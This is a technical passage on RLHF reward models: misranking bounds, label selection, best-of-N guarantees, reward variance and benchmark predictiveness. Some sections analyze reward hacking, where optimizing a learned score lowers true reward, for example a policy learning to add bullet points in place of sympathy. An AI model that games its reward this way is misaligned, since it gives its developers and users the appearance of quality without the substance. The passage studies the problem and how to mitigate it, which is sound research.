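Let p be the true probability that people prefer the better response of a pair, and p̂ the probability that the reward model predicts. The excess loss is the average Bradley–Terry loss on new comparisons minus the lowest achievable average. On one pair it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence

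KL(p‖p̂) = p·log(p/p̂) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − p̂)).

Pinsker's inequality states that this is at least 2(p − p̂)². If the reward model misranks a pair with a gap of at least γ, then p is at least σ(γ) and p̂ is at most 1/2. The excess loss on that pair is therefore at least 2(σ(γ) − 1/2)². Since the excess loss is never negative on any pair, Markov's inequality gives

P[misranked and Δ ≥ γ] ≤ excess loss/(2(σ(γ) − 1/2)²).

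The bound has the same denominator as the majority-vote formula, and for small γ it is about 8·(excess loss)/γ². With an excess loss of 0.01, at most 9.4% of pairs can have a gap of at least 1 and be misranked. The limit falls to 3.4% for a gap of at least 2, but exceeds 100% for a gap of at least 0.2, which makes it uninformative there. Using the exact divergence instead of Pinsker's inequality would lower the 9.4% only to 9.0%.

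The range of the rewards has dropped out, because overestimating a gap that is already large adds almost nothing to the excess loss. This matters a great deal for the number of comparisons. In large samples, a correct linear model with d weights has an average excess loss of about d/(2n). To keep the share of misranked pairs with a gap of at least γ below s, it is then enough to have

n = d/(4s(σ(γ) − 1/2)²).

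With 1,000 features and s = 5%, this is about 94,000 comparisons for γ = 1 and about 333,000 for γ = 0.5. If reward differences can be as large as 6, bounding ranking accuracy through the error in the rewards would require about 8 million comparisons for γ = 1, even with the better factor of 1/κ.

In practice, an evaluator can measure the loss but not the excess. If every pair had a gap of 1, the lowest possible loss would be 0.58, so a measured loss of 0.59 would mean an excess of 0.01. With real labels, the minimum is unknown for the same reason as the ceiling on label agreement. The argument also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the new pairs come from the same distribution as the pairs used to measure the loss.

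The 1/γ² requirement applies to ranking responses correctly. Learning a good policy can take fewer comparisons, because confusing two nearly equal responses does little harm. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that on the order of 1/ε comparisons suffice to come within ε of the best value when training penalizes distance from the starting policy.

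### Should people label close pairs or clear ones?

Sun and colleagues give advice that seems contradictory. Based on one of their results, they recommend comparing responses with fairly similar rewards. They convert an error in probability into an error in reward by dividing by p(1 − p), which is tiny when nearly everyone agrees and so magnifies the error. But they also show that annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference in reward is large, and they recommend ways to increase it.

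How informative a label is depends on what we want to estimate. Fisher information measures how much one observation narrows down an unknown quantity. For the reward gap Δ between two responses, a label's information is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the label favors the first response. This is highest for close pairs. For the weight on a feature that differs between the responses, a larger difference in the feature also increases the information, because it makes the weight's effect easier to see. Relative to the size of the weight, the information is Δ²·p(1 − p).

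| Gap Δ | People who prefer the better response | Information about the gap | Information about a feature's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.09 |

The last column peaks at a gap of about 2.4. With 100 labels, the estimated weight has a standard error of about 15% at that gap, but about 100% at a gap of 0.2, where even the weight's sign is in doubt. Because a reward model learns weights that many responses share, fairly clear pairs are better than close ones for most purposes, until the gap is so wide that almost everyone agrees. Labels on pairs with wider gaps still confirm that a feature is good, but they don't show how it should trade off against others.

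Lin and colleagues tested wide gaps on Anthropic-HH by training a reward model on about 120,000 pairs, then training a new one on only the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. They used the new model to train a policy and had GPT-4 compare the policy's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. The table shows win rates in percent, using the best result among the subset sizes they tried.

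| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Widest predicted gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 (40% of pairs) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 (60% of pairs) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 (50% of pairs) |

With 512 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the lead of 6 to 9 points over random subsets is probably real. But the filter didn't improve ranking accuracy. On an ordinary test set, the reward models trained on filtered, random and full data agreed with the labels about equally often. Filtering did raise the accuracy implied by the models' score gaps. That could mean a clearer training signal for the policy, but training only on clear pairs would also make a reward model more confident, whether or not its accuracy justified that confidence.

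The theory behind the filter is less convincing than the results. Lin and colleagues argue that using a single label per pair biases the loss, most of all on close pairs. But if labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the deviations in single labels are random and average out over a large dataset. A simpler explanation is that many labels on close pairs were bad. GPT-4 judged 512 of the training pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the dataset's label on 83% of pairs in the fifth with the widest predicted gaps, and on less than half in the fifth with the narrowest. Reward models trained on the pairs with the narrowest gaps were less than 50% accurate, which random label noise alone would not cause.

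Sun and colleagues widen the reward gaps between paired responses by pairing responses to different prompts. They used a gold reward model to generate 40,000 noisy labels for each of six language models, on both the helpful and the harmless parts of Anthropic-HH. They judged each learned reward model by the gold reward of the response it scored highest among 500. Training on cross-prompt pairs worked better than training on same-prompt pairs.

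Two further tests support their explanation that the gap between paired responses is responsible. In one, they generated 10 responses per prompt and paired the two in the middle of the gold ranking. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve on a random response, and cross-prompt pairs helped a lot. In the other, they paired the best response with the worst, and most of the advantage of cross-prompt pairs disappeared. Randomly chosen pairs had gaps about as small as those of the middle pairs, so ordinary datasets may have the same weakness.

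I would expect less from real annotators.

A gold reward model scores every response on one scale, so it can compare a poem with a recipe, but people may have no clear answer about which is better. A cross-prompt label can also reflect that one prompt was easier to answer well, which doesn't help rank two responses to the same prompt.

Best-of-N sampling is a more common way to widen gaps. Developers sample N responses, have someone pick the best, and pair it with a random one of the others or with the worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such pairs. In the cleanest case, the rejected response is a separate random draw and the labels are always right. If no single response is very likely, the learned reward is then approximately

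(N − 1)·log F(y) + a constant,

where F(y) is the share of responses that are no better than y. The order is correct, but the learned gaps depend on how many responses lie between two others, not on how much better one is. Between a median response and one at the 90th percentile, the learned gap is 1.8 for N = 4 and 8.8 for N = 16.

A larger N makes these gaps easier to learn but leaves parts of the range almost untested. Two responses from the worse half can form a pair only if all N samples are from that half, which happens 25% of the time for N = 2, 6% for N = 4 and 0.002% for N = 16. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating responses is the main cost. They also suggest sampling more responses whose quality falls between those that are most important to tell apart. Their experiments on synthetic and real preferences support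 the predicted effects.

A pair with an ideal gap can still add little to what thousands of earlier labels already provide. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the pair whose feature difference z is least covered by past comparisons, which is the one with the largest zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z. Chen and colleagues extend the idea to neural networks by choosing pairs that most increase the smallest eigenvalue of Σ.

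The method was tested on a simulated running robot, using a reward model with 84 parameters. After training on 100 comparisons, the model ranked 73.4% of 10,000 pairs correctly. Collecting 50 more trajectories at random raised this to 77.4%, while collecting 50 with the method raised it to 96.4%. The gain is large, but the true reward was known and the model was tiny. For a large language model, the smallest eigenvalue is difficult to calculate, and it is always zero when there are more parameters than comparisons. Developers could still apply the linear version to the last layer alone, where a few thousand features make the calculation practical.

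## Does a more accurate reward model produce better responses?

Whether a more accurate reward model produces better responses depends on how developers use it. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model always selects the best of the N responses. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the score differences, and a policy can learn more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from a mediocre one.

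### Best-of-N at different accuracies

Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model can beat a perfectly accurate one at best-of-N. If the ranking is perfect, the response with the highest score among the N samples also has the highest true reward.

The Gaussian model shows what lower accuracy costs. With standard deviation σ for true rewards and s for errors, a response that scores t above average has an expected true reward only tσ²/(σ² + s²) above average. It follows that best-of-N achieves a share σ/√(σ² + s²) of the gain that perfect accuracy would bring, whatever the value of N. Combining this with the earlier formula for accuracy gives

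share of the possible gain = sin(π·(accuracy − 1/2)).

| Accuracy | Share of the possible gain | Gain with N = 16, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 0.55 |
| 75% | 71% | 1.25 |
| 85% | 89% | 1.57 |
| 95% | 99% | 1.74 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.77 |

Raising accuracy from 60% to 75% more than doubles the gain, while going from 85% to 100% adds only 12%. In this model, higher accuracy always helps, and so do more samples. Both results follow from the assumption that large errors are rare and unrelated to quality.

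### A guarantee for win rate

A policy's win rate is the probability that its response has a higher true reward than one from the base policy, which generates the samples. Ties count as one half. Sriraman and Block bound the win rate of best-of-N using only ε, the rate at which the reward model misranks pairs of responses from the base policy. Their bound holds for any pattern of errors.

Suppose that no two scores tie. Take the N samples and one extra response from the base policy. Each of the N + 1 responses is equally likely to score highest, so the best-of-N response outscores the extra one with probability N/(N + 1). Some of these wins may be false. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as before, so misranked pairs become at most N times as common, and Sriraman and Block's Lemma 4 gives

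true win rate ≥ N/(N + 1) − Nε.

The right side is largest when N is about 1/√ε − 1, where it equals (1 − √ε)². With ε = 1%, best-of-9 wins at least 81% of the time, but the guarantee falls to zero at N = 99.

The bound can guarantee a higher win rate than the 50% of a single random sample only if ε is below 1/12, which means an accuracy above about 92% on the base policy's own responses. This holds for any N. The bound is also pessimistic in ordinary cases. In the Gaussian model with s = 0.5 and σ = 1, accuracy is 85% and best-of-4 wins about 77% of the time, but the bound guarantees only 21%.

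Theorem 3 of the same paper compares best-of-N with an arbitrary policy π*. Up to a constant factor, the win rate of best-of-N falls short of that of π* by at most

N·ε·log(1/ε) + E_M, where M = N/log(1/ε).

As before, E_M is the amount by which π*'s probability for a response exceeds M times the base policy's, summed over all responses where it does. It is large if π* often returns responses that N samples would rarely include. More samples reduce E_M but increase the first term.

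If no scores tie, the simpler bound has no logarithms. Apart from the excess E_M, the win rate of π* is at most 1 − 1/(2M), which is the win rate of choosing at random from the best 1/M of all responses. Best-of-N with N = 2M − 1 has exactly this win rate under the learned scores, so its true win rate is at most (2M − 1)ε + E_M below that of π*.

Theorem 4 shows that no method that draws samples from the base policy and uses only their learned scores can do much better than best-of-N in the worst case. For any such method, the proof adds true reward to a rare set of responses that the method seldom picks. The shortfall is then at least a constant times the smallest value of Mε + E_M over all M. Best-of-N can still do badly in the worst case if ε is large.

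### Why too many samples do harm

Suppose one response in a thousand is terrible, and the reward model gives these responses its highest scores but ranks all the others correctly. It misorders only pairs with exactly one terrible response, so its accuracy is 99.8%.

| Samples N | Chance of returning a terrible response | True win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 90% |
| 30 | 3% | 94% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% |
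| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Up to about 30 samples, the benefit of having more responses to choose from outweighs the risk of picking a terrible one. Beyond that, the samples are increasingly likely to include a terrible response, and the reward model always picks it. This is reward hacking, in which optimizing a learned score lowers the true reward.

As a simple remedy, Sriraman and Block propose returning a random response from the top-scoring 1/M of the samples instead of the single highest-scoring one. Up to a constant factor, the method's shortfall is at most E_M + Mε + 1/N, which doesn't grow with N. In the example, choosing at random from the top 100 of 3,000 samples gives a win rate of about 95%, and drawing more samples no longer lowers it. But developers still have to choose M, and the method needs more samples than best-of-30 for a similar result.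 Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain more popular where developers can tune N.

### Why expected reward is harder to guarantee

A high win rate doesn't guarantee a high average reward. When a very valuable solution is rare, as in the earlier example, a reward model can rank almost every pair correctly and still miss most of the available reward.

Huang and colleagues (2025) analyzed average reward directly. According to Sriraman and Block, they assumed a small mean squared error (MSE) on the base policy's responses instead of a small misranking rate. Best-of-N makes any response at most N times as likely as it is under the base policy, so the average of the squared probability ratio is at most N. By Tang and colleagues' inequality, the average true reward then differs from the average learned reward by at most √(N·MSE), which is 0.4 when the MSE is 0.01 and N = 16. This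 limit also grows with N, so too many samples can do harm under either assumption.

Huang and colleagues concluded that best-of-N is suboptimal for average reward, and that a more complicated method, which penalizes responses the base policy rarely produces, is optimal. Sriraman and Block reach the opposite conclusion because they measure success by win rate. They also construct cases in which the more complicated method's win-rate shortfall exceeds that of their own remedy by an arbitrarily large factor. Both results can hold because average reward and win rate are different goals, though the two coincide when every response is simply right or wrong. The win rate is then 1/2 plus half the difference in average reward, and well-tuned best-of-N is optimal for both.

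Win rate seems the better goal for a chatbot whose answers differ mainly in style and clarity. It is a poor goal when a few mistakes do far more harm than the rest, because it counts a disastrous answer as the same loss as one slightly worse than the alternative.

### How the gain grows with the number of comparisons

More comparisons generally make a reward model more accurate, and a more accurate one can be optimized further before reward hacking begins. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias quantify this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They measure optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base policy, which is the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the new policy's responses. For best-of-N, the usual formula for this divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8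 for N = 16.

In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is suitable for a given prompt. A policy that uses M comparisons and has a divergence of at most K satisfies

gain in average true reward ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

One half of the bound applies even with perfect knowledge of the rewards, because moving a policy by a divergence of K can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K). The other half comes from limited knowledge. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of which suit the prompt, and the comparisons give no information about other responses. At best, the policy can select the highest of about 2pM normally distributed rewards, and that maximum grows only as the square root of the logarithm of 2pM.

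A gain of this order is provably achievable by choosing about √(2M) responses, comparing every pair, and using the resulting ranking. Noisy Bradley–Terry labels leave the upper bound unchanged but lower the achievable gain by a constant factor that depends on the noise. The divergence budget K should therefore grow in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one mostly adds risk.

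To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward model and trained smaller ones with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. The training data contained 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs each. They increased the number of training pairs, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, then ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts with N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward at any N.

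For the smallest reward model with exact labels, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain across ten training set sizes. A curve in √M explained 80.3%, and one in M explained 57.1%. The fits with noisy labels were slightly worse, at 94.7% to 96.3%. Using exponential tilting instead of best-of-N made little difference. Exponential tilting multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its scaled score.

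The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. It is less decisive between √(log M) and log M. The log M curve explained 99.0% in the first case and fit slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest reward model with noisy labels. The √(log M) curve fit better by a statistically clear margin only for the two larger models with exact labels. The two curves are hard to tell apart because they flatten similarly over this range.

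The good fit also doesn't confirm the theory behind the formula. In the theory, comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset. But the experiment tested only new responses to new prompts, so all of the gain came from features that responses share. Whether or not the theory is right, returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) from 2.5 to 3.6, and another 500-fold increase would raise it only to 4.3.

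### Reward variance

Policy gradient methods in reinforcement learning change the policy gradually by sampling responses, scoring them, and making those with above-average scores more likely. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, each update barely changes the policy.

Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the learned score over the policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared predicted gap between two independent responses. Reward variance therefore depends on the sizes of the predicted gaps but not on their signs, which are the only part of the gaps that affects accuracy.

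For a policy with only two possible responses, each with its own adjustable parameter, the log odds of the better response grow during training at a rate of 2q(1 − q)g, where q is its probability and g is how much higher the reward model scores it. The reward model ranks the pair correctly whether g is 2 or 0.02, but training takes 100 times as long with the smaller gap.

Theorem 1 of their paper extends this to language models in general. It gives a lower bound on the time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to

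(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

and it applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and also keeps it from growing quickly later. However, the constant in front shrinks with the square of the maximum response length, so the theorem doesn't give useful estimates of actual training times.

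Scaling up the scores doesn't solve the problem of low variance in practice. Multiplying every score by 10 would multiply the variance by 100, but it would also amplify the noise in the gradient estimate, which training computes from a limited number of samples. In preliminary experiments, scaling didn't change the results. A more serious cause of low variance is a reward model that separates unlikely responses well but gives similar scores to the ones the policy usually produces.

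Theorem 2 states that for any starting policy, the true reward rises arbitrarily slowly under some perfectly accurate reward model and much faster under some reward model that is nearly always wrong. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above the rest and puts all other pairs in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy is at most 0.2%. A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two accuracy levels.

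The theorem proves that accuracy alone can't predict training speed, but not that such extreme cases are common. It assumes a separate parameter for every response and exact gradients. The "fast" training time is also inversely proportional to the good response's starting probability, so training is still slow if the policy almost never produces that response at first.

### How accuracy and variance combine

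A short calculation relates the two measures. Suppose that training changes the policy by exponential tilting, the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. As the tilting increases from zero, the average true reward initially grows at a rate equal to the covariance of the true and learned rewards:

rate of gain = correlation × (standard deviation of learned scores) × (standard deviation of true rewards).

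In the Gaussian model, the correlation is sin(π·(accuracy − 1/2)), the same factor as for best-of-N. The standard deviation of the learned scores is the square root of the reward variance. This second factor does not affect best-of-N, so higher accuracy is a safer goal for that method.

### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the role of variance with the language model Pythia-2.8B, using a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward model. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, each with a different share of on-policy pairs, which are pairs of responses from the starting policy. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other language models. A sixth reward model compressed the gold rewards without changing their order, so it had perfect accuracy but low variance. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale.

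| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold rewards | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy three times with each reward model, for six passes through the prompts each time. The gold reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate, compressed model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, training with one of the learned models worked better than training with the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward leveled off earlier under the learned models and sometimes fell.

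The next table shows how strongly each measure correlates with the increase in gold reward after one pass. The rank correlation uses only the order of the values.

| Measure | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback | −0.51 | −0.54 |
| Average of variance and both accuracies combined | 0.94 | 0.83 |

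These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The rank correlations come from only six reward models, so even 0.71 could easily be due to chance, and the compressed model has a large effect on them. On-policy accuracy and reward variance rank the five ordinary models in exactly the same order, so those models can't show which of the two made the difference. Only the compressed model, which nobody would build for practical use, separates them. Razin and colleagues note that the negative correlations need not hold for other sets of reward models.

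The difference between the two kinds of accuracy matters more in practice. Of the five models, the one trained only on UltraFeedback pairs had the highest accuracy on that dataset and the lowest on the policy's own responses. Reward models of this kind worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking. A benchmark made of other language models' responses would have ranked the UltraFeedback-only model first.

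The covariance formula explains part of the results. Without the factor for true rewards, which is the same for every model, the formula gives 0.38 for the model with only on-policy pairs, 0.15 for the one with none, and at most 0.33 for the compressed model. But it gives 0.51 for the gold reward model, so it can't explain why a learned model did better than the gold model at first.

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model varied from one language model to another and wasn't always the most accurate. This fits their Theorem 3, which shows that a reward model can have high variance for one policy and low for another.

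### Errors that help

Shang and colleagues give a possible reason why a learned reward can beat the true one. They analyze a simple policy in which each response has its own features, and training uses exact gradients. The parameter that controls the probability of response y then grows at the rate

π(y) × (learned score of y − average learned score).

A response gains the most probability if the policy already produces it often and it scores above average, so the effect of a reward model's error on training depends on both factors.

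An error is usually harmless if it leaves a response's score below the average. Training will make the policy less likely to produce that response whether its score is −0.5 or −0.9. The error can still do harm if the response is actually the best one.

Errors on very unlikely responses are also benign, at least early in training. Shang and colleagues prove that such errors barely change the policy if the responses' starting probability is small enough. But with features of length 1, the required probability falls by a factor of about 22,000 for each additional unit of training time. The guarantee is therefore weak for long training runs. Best-of-N with thousands of samples can also find such responses immediately.

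Errors in a reward model can help training when they lower the scores of mediocre responses. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and many poor responses, each with a reward of −1, share the remaining 79%. The average reward is −0.62. If training uses the true rewards, the parameter of the mediocre response grows at a rate of 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.28, compared with 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best response. The mediocre response gains so much faster that the probability of the best one falls at first. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a score of −1, only the best response scores above average, and its probability rises from the start.

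Shang and colleagues prove that this kind of error can shorten training by an arbitrarily long time if the best response is rare enough at the start. Training time is at least of order p^(−14/13) with the true reward and at most of order 1/p with the error, where p is the best response's starting probability. The proven effect is modest in relative terms, since making that response ten trillion times rarer raises the ratio of these bounds only tenfold. The effect also depends on the responses' features, because learning the mediocre response can help the policy reach the best one if their features are similar.

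The harmful errors are those that overrate bad responses. If the reward model scores a bad response above the best one, training moves the policy toward the bad response. If the bad response scores only somewhat above average but is common, it can still delay training in the same way as a mediocre response.

The same reasoning applies to partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the policy to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only full success could teach both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both methods usually worked. There were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit succeeded.

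### Can a better accuracy measure predict training results?

Shang and colleagues designed harm-aware accuracy to exclude harmless mistakes. It counts a prompt as correct if the preferred response scores above every alternative, or if every alternative scores below the policy's average score on that prompt. Evaluators estimate this average from sampled responses, so they have to recalculate the measure for each policy.

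The measure still doesn't account for how much better one response truly is than another. Suppose a policy produces the four answers about the blue sky equally often. Their average learned score on the shifted scale is 0.7, and C scores 1.3, so ranking C above B counts as a mistake even though B is only slightly better.

The researchers compared the measures using 13 reward models and four Llama, OLMo and Qwen language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each language model with each reward model three times, again with ArmoRM as the gold reward model. Then they ranked the reward models by accuracy and by the resulting increase in gold reward.

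Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but all the rank correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to produce didn't consistently help. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor than accuracy on the training prompts.

With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.3 when there is no true relationship, so a correlation of 0.4 for one language model could arise by chance. The case for harm-aware accuracy depends on its advantage recurring across datasets, gold reward models and ways of judging the results. There is stronger evidence that ordinary accuracy predicts response quality only weakly, since a close relationship would have produced much higher correlations.

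### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write an explanation before they choose a response. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models that had almost the same label agreement on three benchmarks, using each to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's results on science, coding, instruction following and general tasks kept improving when Qwen3-14B was the reward model, but collapsed when RRM-32B was.

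The explanations differed more than the choices. In one example, a user describes a presentation that went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because that reply has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgments can learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. Lai and colleagues define spurious correctness as the share of correct choices that have a faulty explanation. Their fidelity score is the share of all pairs for which the model both chooses correctly and gives a sound explanation.

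| Benchmark | Label agreement: Qwen3-14B | Label agreement: RRM-32B | Fidelity: Qwen3-14B | Fidelity: RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 44.5% | 30.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 70.2% | 56.0% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 41.1% | 24.5% |

In the paper's experiments, the fidelity score predicted training results better than label agreement did. However, Gemini-3-Pro wrote or compiled the reference explanations and also judged whether other explanations matched them. It received the best fidelity score on HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2 and the third-best on PPE-Preference. The score may therefore partly measure how closely a reward model reasons like Gemini-3-Pro, although the judge's verdicts were also checked against human annotators.

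Another way to improve prediction is to make the benchmark resemble the intended use. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of responses built around what individual users wanted from an answer. For each pair, a language model wrote one response to satisfy the user's criteria and another to avoid them. Human annotators rated both responses highly for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On the personal criteria, however, the responses written to satisfy them averaged about 4.9 out of 5, and the others about 1.5.

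Gemini-3-Flash had the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, at 75.94%. It also generated the responses, which may have given it an advantage. Most of the reward models received no information about the user, so their accuracy reflects how much a user's personal preferences overlap with general ones.

Ma and colleagues find that their benchmark predicts the results of both best-of-N and reinforcement learning significantly better than earlier benchmarks for personalization. Some advantage is expected, because they judged those results by the same kind of personal criteria they used to build the pairs. That match is useful to a developer working on personalization, but the result doesn't show that the benchmark would predict results on coding or safety.

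### What accuracy still protects against

High reward variance makes a policy change quickly, but accuracy determines whether the change is an improvement. In Razin and colleagues' experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest increase in learned reward. Because the model was inaccurate, that increase didn't lead to a higher gold reward.

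Accuracy matters more as training continues. Early on, a less accurate reward model can work well if it strongly steers the policy in roughly the right direction. Later, the policy produces more responses that the reward model overrates, and the gold reward can start to fall. Developers often limit this risk by training for only a few passes, but low variance in the reward model's scores does the most harm in such short runs.

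Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. A smaller divergence preserves more of the policy's earlier abilities and keeps its responses closer to those on which developers measured the reward model's accuracy.
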